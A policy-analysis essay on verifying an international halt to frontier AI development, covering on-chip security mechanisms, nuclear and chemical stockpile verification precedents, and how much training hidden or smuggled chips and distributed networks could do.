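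CNAS points out that many chips already have some of the necessary features. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner can't look into. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute used the technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But they also cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after selling it, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

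### How much of the work has begun

The published estimates count time from the start of serious work. The last column shows when each project would have been ready if that work had begun when its estimate was published.

| Project | Estimate published | Time needed | Ready if work had begun then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security in new chips (CNAS) | January 2024 | 18 months to 4 years | July 2025 to January 2028 |
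| One retrofit, designed and tested (Scher and Thiergart) | November 2024 | Under 2 years | Before November 2026 |
| FlexHEGs in use (*Technical Options*) | June 2025 | 2 to 4 years | June 2027 to June 2029 |
| Checks on data-centre computing (Harack and colleagues) | July 2025 | Up to 5 years | By July 2030 |
| Demonstration gateway (Cankaya and colleagues) | June 2026 | A few months | Around the end of 2026 |

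Research on devices outside the chip has begun on a small scale. Kimpson tested one chip, and Amodo's pilot uses one rack. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in software at 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, mostly from existing components.

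Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for work on hardware mechanisms more broadly. Governments had not visibly begun the kind of joint effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind, and AI chips were only a small part of the US–China talks of 2026.

Work on chips that govern themselves has only partly begun. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a personal newsletter, cuts about a year from CNAS's timeline for the ideal version because of recent progress on flexHEGs and similar projects, but calls the size of this adjustment very unclear. CNAS appears to assume that chip companies would lead the work, whereas smaller firms such as Tamper Sec and Earendil have led on protection against tampering. Nvidia's daily attestation of its Blackwell chips is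 a start on one of the functions CNAS describes, but it doesn't show an outside authority what the chips are computing.

### Smugglers, states and chip makers

Researchers disagree partly because they have different kinds of cheating in mind. CNAS considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A company that would lose its export licence if an inspector found signs of tampering has good reason not to tamper. For such a company, it may be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves lasting marks and inspectors need to visit only occasionally. If a government has expelled the inspectors, nobody can check for those marks, so the chips themselves have to resist the attack.

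Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state will try to cheat. They conclude that ruling out large training runs at known sites "appears difficult" and that most of the methods they studied need years of research. Harack and colleagues assume similarly hard conditions but sound more hopeful, mainly because they are describing what a serious programme could achieve. Scher worked on both reports, which suggests that the two views are closer than they sound.

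Koopmanschap and Barten go further and expect inspectors, sensors and re-running computations to be enough to prevent violations at monitored sites. However, they don't consider legal, commercial or political obstacles, and they rely on a complete shutdown if the other checks fail. Their confidence is well founded if the chips are switched off, but less so if the chips are allowed to keep running.

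An attacker could also tamper with a chip before its owner receives it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed and finds that no single technique provides enough protection. Beijing would have to worry about tampering with Nvidia's chips, and Washington with Huawei's. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids some of this problem because each government can check the signals with its own equipment. Functions inside the chip may therefore be ready sooner for use against smugglers, but two rival governments would probably find it easier to agree on devices outside the chip.

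## How long it took to account for nuclear and chemical stockpiles

No state has declared all its AI chips to a rival, so the timetables proposed for chips are based on plans and models. The closest measured evidence comes from arms control, where several states have had to list weapons materials they already held and inspectors have had to decide whether to believe the lists. In the cases below, the lists arrived within weeks, and inspectors could check the listed items within a year. Inspectors took about two years to conclude that nothing was missing in the best case, and in the worst case they still could not conclude this after eleven years.

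Inspectors call a declaration correct if the listed items are where it says they are, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If China declared 900,000 chips, American inspectors could test correctness by working through the list. To test completeness, they would have to search undeclared sites for chips that might not exist. A country can pass the first test but not the second. In its safeguards statement for 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material was in peaceful use, but could not conclude this for all nuclear material in Iran.

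### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1989 and had material for a seventh. Their cores were made of highly enriched uranium, which contains a far higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than the 0.7% in natural uranium. In February 1990, the president ordered the weapons dismantled. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, its inspection agreement took effect on 16 September, and it submitted its first declaration on 30 October. The declaration came 44 days after the agreement took effect but 20 months after the order to dismantle. The last of the weapons uranium had returned to the civilian atomic energy corporation only that September.

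Inspections began in November 1991. Checking that the declaration was correct took several months, according to Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) in the IAEA's bulletin. In August 1992, ten months after the declaration, inspectors measured the stocks at different sites almost simultaneously, which made it hard to show them the same material twice.

Completeness was harder, because South Africa had enriched uranium for years with no inspectors present. VERTIC (2021), a British non-profit that works on treaty verification, calls this the only practical experience of checking how much material such a programme had made. The inspectors compared what went into the enrichment plant with what came out:

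uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses.

The two sides didn't match, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The likely reason was that the plant's managers had measured the depleted uranium, a cheap by-product, carelessly. Small errors matter here. A thousand tonnes of depleted uranium with 0.4% uranium-235 contains 4 tonnes of the isotope, so an error of 1% is 40 kg, and the IAEA treats 25 kg in highly enriched form as enough for a bomb. (The thousand tonnes is an illustration, not South Africa's figure.)

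The team made four more visits and went through many thousands of operating records. In September 1993, 22 months after the declaration, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced. A similar discrepancy at a second plant, which made fuel for power stations, was still unresolved.

The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s, and the plant's electricity records went back to 1980. South Africa kept the names of some foreign uranium suppliers confidential, so the inspectors never saw the shipping documents from those suppliers.

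The inspectors also had to be told about South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which President de Klerk revealed in March 1993, after 16 months of inspections. In 1992 they had visited the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s. Their report described a metal shed with a concrete ramp but didn't mention the shafts. South Africa's first declaration had included the weapons uranium without saying what it had been for.

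The IAEA's final conclusion took much longer. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the states where all nuclear material was in peaceful use. Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's representative on the IAEA's board, said that this had taken "nearly 18 years" and cited that as a sign of how thorough and time-consuming the work was. Much of the delay came from the IAEA's requirements for access rather than from doubts about South Africa. The agency draws this conclusion only for states that grant it wider access under an Additional Protocol, a type of agreement it created in 1997. South Africa adopted one in 2002, and the conclusion took another eight years.

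### Chemical weapons in Syria and Libya

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each new member to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days after the convention takes effect for that country. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declaration.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. The Convention took effect there on 14 October, and nine days later Syria submitted a declaration listing about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 23 sites. Inspectors, working during a civil war, had visited 21 of the sites by the end of October. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

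By then the OPCW had set up a special team because it doubted that the declaration was complete. Over the next decade Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, and the team found traces of chemicals that it didn't explain. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved.

Libya also met its deadline, in March 2004. In late 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new government declared another stock that included shells filled with mustard agent. The old government had hidden it for more than seven years while taking part in inspections. The Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

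| | South Africa, nuclear | Syria, chemical |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 44 days after the agreement took effect | 9 days after the Convention took effect |
| Declared stocks checked | About 10 months after the declaration | Most sites visited within weeks, chemicals removed within 8 months |
| Confidence that nothing was left out | About 2 years for weapons uranium, 19 for all nuclear material | Still lacking after 11 years |

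Syria completed its declaration and early inspections faster than South Africa did, so quick, smooth progress through these steps is weak evidence of whether a state is hiding something.

### What Baker draws from the nuclear record

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed half a century of nuclear inspections for what they suggest about AI. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and was later first author of the RAND report on verification.

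The IAEA has a strong record of verifying that what states declare is correct. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the agency's standard agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under the same agreements, without the IAEA noticing. When it investigated hidden sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from national intelligence services.

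The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but concedes that hardly any state has tested it. The system is also slow. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

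Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Preparing would mean developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited early system with the legal power to expand. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all declared sites and then to suspected ones. But that took about thirty years, a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a halt soon.

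In an appendix, Baker works out how inspectors could account for AI chips. Under his hypothetical treaty, every advanced chip has a unique identifier, and data-centre chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or destruction sites, or in transit between them. Inspectors would then have to detect each way of evading the count.

| Way to hide chips | Main checks |
|---|---|
| A factory under-reports its output | Meters on the machines, purchases of materials, guards at the exits |
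| A declared factory has undeclared machines | Inspections, checks of the floor plan, suppliers' sales |
| A secret factory makes chips | Satellites, suppliers' sales, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Someone removes chips from a declared site or a shipment | Random checks of identifiers, cameras |
| An owner pretends to destroy chips | Inspectors at the destruction, or storage until the chips are obsolete |
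| Chips run in an undeclared data centre | Satellites, purchases of equipment, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Chips sit unlisted in a declared data centre | Counts, searches for hidden rooms, checks on anything leaving |

Baker counts at least five layers of detection against hidden chips and considers the system highly reliable. At least two layers detect chips on their way to a secret location, at least two detect the location itself, and the fifth relies on people who reveal what they know. The first two work only if someone has declared the chips. For tens of millions of chips sold before any treaty, an authority might therefore start with only the other three layers, which most resemble the search for secret nuclear sites.

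The workload for checking declared chips looks manageable. To have a 90% chance of noticing that some are missing, inspectors need to check roughly

2.3 × declared chips ÷ missing chips.

If states declared 45 million chips and 10,000 of them were missing, a random sample of about 10,400 would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of any size would still leave out undeclared chips, because it is drawn from the declaration. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Its verification budget in 2022 was around $150 million, less than the price of 5,000 H100s.

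### How far the comparison holds

Chips should be easier to count than uranium. They are whole objects, so inspectors would not face the kind of careless measurements that delayed the South African inquiry. A few companies make nearly all of them and have sales records. For Nvidia's chips, an authority could begin with the number sold, whereas the IAEA's inspectors had to reconstruct the equivalent total for South Africa's uranium. For Huawei's chips, American inspectors would be working from old factory records supplied by the state they were checking, much as the IAEA was in 1991. Governments could help now by requiring chip makers and data centres to keep their records, since South Africa's survived partly by chance.

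Running chips are also easier to detect than stored uranium, because they need electricity and cooling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to mask both, such as building the data centre inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Chips in storage use no power, so they would be as hard to find as uranium in a vault.

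Nuclear and chemical inspectors can test for physical traces of past activity, a method with no obvious counterpart for chips. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can pick up years later by wiping a surface with a cloth. The IAEA found unexplained uranium this way at three sites in Iran, and samples also helped to expose gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. If a hidden cluster of chips had been moved, the empty hall and its cooling equipment would be only weak evidence that it had been there.

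Inspectors can still catch a false declaration through its details. Baker points out that a state must tell a more elaborate lie when it has to report exact places and quantities. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large amount of the mineral barite for hospital radiation rooms, but the purpose listed in the shipping papers was acid filtration. A government hiding chips would likewise have to explain its purchases of transformers, network switches and cooling equipment.

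Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so it was still worth knowing in 2010 whether South Africa had hidden any in 1991. But if most chips wear out or become obsolete in about five years, a nineteen-year search would span nearly four generations of them. An authority doesn't need to be as certain about old chips, provided that nobody can replace them.

But chip monitoring needs answers much sooner, because hidden chips can still do forbidden work. The IAEA schedules inspections to catch a diversion before a state could finish a weapon, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. At the training speed MIRI assumes, any cluster of more than about 390 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, so even monthly inspections would be too far apart for clusters above that size.

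The biggest difference between South Africa and the United States or China may be their motives. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it opened every site the inspectors asked to see. Checking its small programme still took two years. The United States and China would each be giving up something they wanted to keep, and would have millions of chips to account for instead of the material for seven bombs. Sales records could shorten the search for Nvidia's chips to less than two years, but two years looks optimistic for chips made in China.

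## What the unlocated chips could do during a halt

While inspectors spend two years checking a declaration, any chips left out of it can keep running. The harm depends on how many chips are hidden and whether they can work together. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If these were linked in a single cluster, they could do as much computation as the training run behind xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest of that year, in about nine days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need almost 16 years.

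### From chips to training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip does 10^15 useful FLOP per second, as MIRI assumes, 660,000 of them do

660,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP per day,

and reach 5 × 10^26 in 8.8 days.

That speed is half the H100's 8-bit peak. At other reasonable speeds, the run would take between one and three weeks. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That implies 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, at which the run would take seven days instead of nine. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% of peak at large data centres, which gives 15 days. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the run would take 22 days. A secret project with a mixture of chips would probably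 take closer to three weeks than one.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | FLOP per day | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time at 40% of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 million (5% of a world stock of 45 million) | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 days | 6 days |
| 660,000 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 8.8 days | 22 days |
| 450,000 (1% of the world stock) | 3.9 × 10^25 | 13 days | 32 days |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 years | 4 years |
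| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^22 | 16 years | 40 years |

If the missing chips are all in one cluster, the difference between 1% and 5% of the stock being missing is about ten days, whereas splitting them into separate clusters of 1,000 chips makes a difference of many years. An authority therefore needs to know the size of the largest hidden cluster as well as the total number of missing chips.

A cluster of 660,000 H100s would be very hard to hide. It would be more than twice the size of the largest data centres at the end of 2025, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, it would need about 800 megawatts, and a site of that size is easy to spot in satellite images. The smuggled chips are therefore unlikely to be in one place, so the nine-day figure is an upper limit on what they could do.

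Grok 4 is also an ageing benchmark. It came out in July 2025, when the computing used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Matching one would take 660,000 chips about three months.

But small clusters can still train useful models. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count it among the near-frontier models of 2025. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that much computing in 58 days, and the training run would use five times the limit in MIRI's draft. Such a run would be a minor problem if the halt is meant to stop anyone from exceeding today's best models, but a serious violation if it is meant to enforce the limit.

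Hidden chips can also run existing models, and they hardly need to be connected to do so. One server with eight chips can hold many models and work on its own. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate Cankaya and colleagues used for their worst case, 1,000 chips would generate about 170 billion tokens a day, whether they were in one building or a hundred. The total number of hidden chips therefore matters much more for inference than how many are in one place. Inference could become the more dangerous use if existing models were good enough to do AI research.

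### Training across scattered machines

Dividing the chips among separate sites would offer less protection if those sites could train one model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two forms of such training. In one, a large company connects several of its own data centres. In the other, a community of volunteers or small firms trains a model over the internet.

The first form is technically easier but hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an illustrative run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Each site would need more than 800 megawatts on average, making it as conspicuous as a single cluster of 660,000 H100s. Progress in the second form is a greater threat to a halt, because its sites can be small.

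The main obstacle is the speed of ordinary internet connections. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and exchanges its adjustments with the other sites after every step. Epoch AI calculates that for a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights, one exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. The run needs 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

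Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares the combined result, with only a slight loss of performance. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 reduces the data by another factor of eight. Together, these changes would in principle reduce 5,000 years of communication to a little over one year.

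Three developers had trained models this way by the end of 2025. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a Chinese model with 1.5 billion weights that used a similar amount of computation, so it was far from the frontier. The largest run of this kind used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 0.1% of what Grok 4 took.

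That share has probably risen since. The computing used in the largest scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as at the frontier. If both trends continued, the largest scattered runs would have reached about 10^25 FLOP, or 0.4% of frontier scale, by December 2026. Epoch expected scattered runs to take about five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, but doubted that their growth would last that long.

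These runs are already large, however, compared with the limits in a halt. The biggest of 2025 used more than half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI would allow for any new training run, and another year of growth at the same rate would bring the largest run to about ten times the limit. Epoch's figures also suggest that better compression and scheduling could support runs about 250 times as large as INTELLECT-1, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though nobody had tested all these techniques together at that scale.

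Adding sites also wastes computing. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect on the model as reducing its training computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of six. By the same rule, 660 sites with 1,000 H100s each would need about 3.5 times as much computing as one cluster. Together they could match Grok 4 in a month if the connections kept up, while one site alone would need 16 years. The one-month estimate is speculative because it extrapolates far beyond eight sites. Even so, an authority can't assume that small clusters will always be harmless.

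Post-training may suit scattered chips better than training a model from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model tries many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. Most of the machines only have to generate answers, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights, with answers from more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the weights.

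A shortage of chips is likely to limit scattered training more than the connections between them. The largest active network that Epoch found in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, did about 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, equivalent to 900 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 at its peak. At that rate, it could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's computers cost about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

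Those examples are weak evidence about a secret project. Folding@home and Bitcoin grew by inviting strangers to join, and a network doing forbidden training could hardly do that without also attracting investigators. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarises research still to be published, concludes that a secret training network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. A government using its own chips wouldn't need volunteers, but it would still need everyone who installed and maintained the chips to keep quiet.

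### Phones and home computers

Training a frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Plan A's estimate, which Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026. Even the largest distributed training runs used AI chips in different locations, not consumer devices. Phones and laptops have so little memory and communicate so slowly that their useful computing speed in training would be far below their nominal speed.

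If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed to train a new frontier model would rise to 10–20% by December. But matching July's best model takes less computing as algorithms improve. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the share needed to match that model would fall to about 3–6% in December and about 1% by the middle of 2028. The lower figures apply during a halt, because a secret developer would only have to match models that existed when the halt began.

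One per cent would still mean tens of millions of devices, and nobody could gather or connect that many in secret. Growth in consumer hardware adds little to the danger, since Astral Codex Ten forecasts that it will double only in the mid-2030s unless AI speeds up the economy.

Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of a halt. They would reconsider if dangerous models had already spread widely or if better algorithms made very small amounts of computing dangerous. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computing their lowest readiness grade, so an authority that later needed to do either would have no working system.

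### How better algorithms shrink the safe remainder

As algorithms and data improve, the FLOP needed for a given capability fall about threefold a year, according to the MIRI draft. An older Epoch estimate, cited in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, has them halving every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold).

With mid-2025 algorithms, a developer would need about 16,000 H100s to match Grok 4 in one year of training. The table shows how that number would fall at each rate, and the results differ greatly within a few years.

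| H100s needed to match Grok 4 in a year | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Mid-2027 | 4,800 | 2,000 | 570 |
| Mid-2030 | 800 | 90 | 4 |

At the central rate, a cluster that an authority could safely ignore in 2025 might be 180 times too large in 2030. At the fastest rate, the four chips needed in 2030 would fit in one server, and no plausible search would find every server. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about Plan A. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, neither government can be sure the other isn't hiding enough of it, so any agreement would have to depend on trust.

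Other measures suggest even faster progress. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)* cites a "densing law", published in Nature Machine Intelligence, by which the capability a model gets from each weight doubles every 3.5 months. That would make models of equal ability about 11 times smaller each year. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less computing to train, because developers often train small models on far more data. The densing law is therefore better evidence about how many copies of a model could run on hidden chips than about what those chips could train.

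Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt even without a ban on research, because developers made past improvements while they had more chips every year for experiments, and a halt would take most of those chips away. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a reader objected that an efficient enough algorithm could make modest hardware sufficient. Another participant replied that most algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, many improvements that help a run with 100,000 chips would do much less for one with 100. The figures for 2030 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although a single unexpected discovery could still make them accurate.

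### What limits on research could achieve

Restrictions on research are meant to slow the decline in the number of chips that can safely stay unlocated. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that could undermine verification. The second group would presumably include better methods for training across scattered sites. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, since they can't find a new algorithm by looking for a factory or power supply.

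A rough example shows how much such limits could help. Suppose a secret project has one cluster of 10,000 H100s and wants to match a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the estimated frontier of December 2026. With unchanged algorithms, it would need nearly 16 years. If the computing required halved every eight months, the project could finish in a little under four years, and would spend most of that time waiting for better algorithms. If the limits stretched the halving time to two years, it would need almost eight years. Over a ten-year halt, the safe remainder would then shrink by a factor of 32, compared with 33,000 if the halving time stayed at eight months.

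Barnett and colleagues consider four ways to enforce such limits. They rate two as highly ready: tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, and instructing AI models not to help with forbidden research. Such instructions would do little about models that people have already downloaded and can retrain. They rate the other two, deciding which research to ban and watching researchers' computers, as medium in readiness, meaning that they would take significant effort.

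Those grades cover only technical difficulty. Watching researchers' computers is much more intrusive than counting chips, and many ideas in AI have uses that nobody would want to ban. Astral Codex Ten mentions easy ways to slow this kind of progress but warns that stopping it completely could take measures that look authoritarian. Weak limits might be enough for a two-year halt, but a twenty-year halt would need strong limits or a much smaller stock of hidden chips.

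Plan A accepts more risk here because it requires companies to publish their research. Its scenario includes a public breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep acquiring skills after its release. The discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan calls this "a huge gift" to any covert project. Legal projects could also use the breakthrough, and they would have far more chips. In a full halt they wouldn't be allowed to use it, so a leak of the same discovery would help only covert projects.

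### Whether a small remainder is tolerable

Supporters of Plan A think a covert project would be too small to compete. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects. The 99% figure looks too high for late 2026, unless many smuggled chips are in large data centres that Beijing would declare. The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 are about 1.5% of a world stock of 45 million, and the share is higher if smuggling continued in 2026. The 99% figure is more plausible for 2029, after several more years of growth in the legal stock.

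In one of the plans they describe, Barnett and colleagues suggest that a halt to chip production could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or on research. If so, a few hundred thousand missing chips would hardly matter. But they wrote in mid-2025 and said the delay would depend on how soon production stopped. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock has since more than tripled. The estimates of algorithmic progress also make a delay of decades hard to believe without limits on research.

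The opposite view is that secret chips matter more when everyone else is allowed to do less. In Plan A's scenario, legal projects would have about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, a thousand times as many as a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s, so the cluster would be almost irrelevant. In a halt under MIRI's limits, the largest legal training run would be 10^24 FLOP. The same cluster could do about 3,000 times that in a year, which would give its owner by far the largest AI project in the world. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about a long shutdown.

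That comparison overstates how quickly the owner would gain an advantage. Existing models would remain available during a halt, so the project would first have to catch up with the best of them. With unchanged algorithms, a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 19 months on 100,000 chips and almost 160 years on 1,000. The danger from the unlocated chips in the first two years therefore depends mainly on whether they include any cluster of tens of thousands. Clusters of that size are also the easiest to find with satellites and electricity records.

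Some people doubt that size relative to other projects is the right measure. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that the human brain may need only about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly what one H100 delivers. If so, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's median estimate could run over a million human-level minds, however many chips the rest of the world had. The post's author replied that this point supports Plan A's decision to hold back algorithms while adding chips. Estimates of the brain's computing speed are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write a program that would run a human-level mind on one H100. If that became possible, even a remainder of 0.1% would be too large.

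A cheating government would also have to compare its hidden chips with its declared ones. If 45 million H100-equivalents were known and 660,000 were not, the known chips could do 68 times as much computing once their owners broke the seals. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls legal chips kept away from dangerous research "dry tinder". But other governments would see an open restart and could respond within days, while a covert project might give them no warning.

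How advanced AI is when the halt begins may matter more than any of these ratios. *Additional research for Plan A* describes covert projects as "much more worrying" if an agreement starts when AI is already speeding up its own development. A secret project that began with a model capable of this could immediately use its hidden chips to develop better algorithms, without first training anything. An authority that could safely leave 1% of the world's chips unlocated in 2026 might have to find nearly all of that 1% if the halt began two years later.
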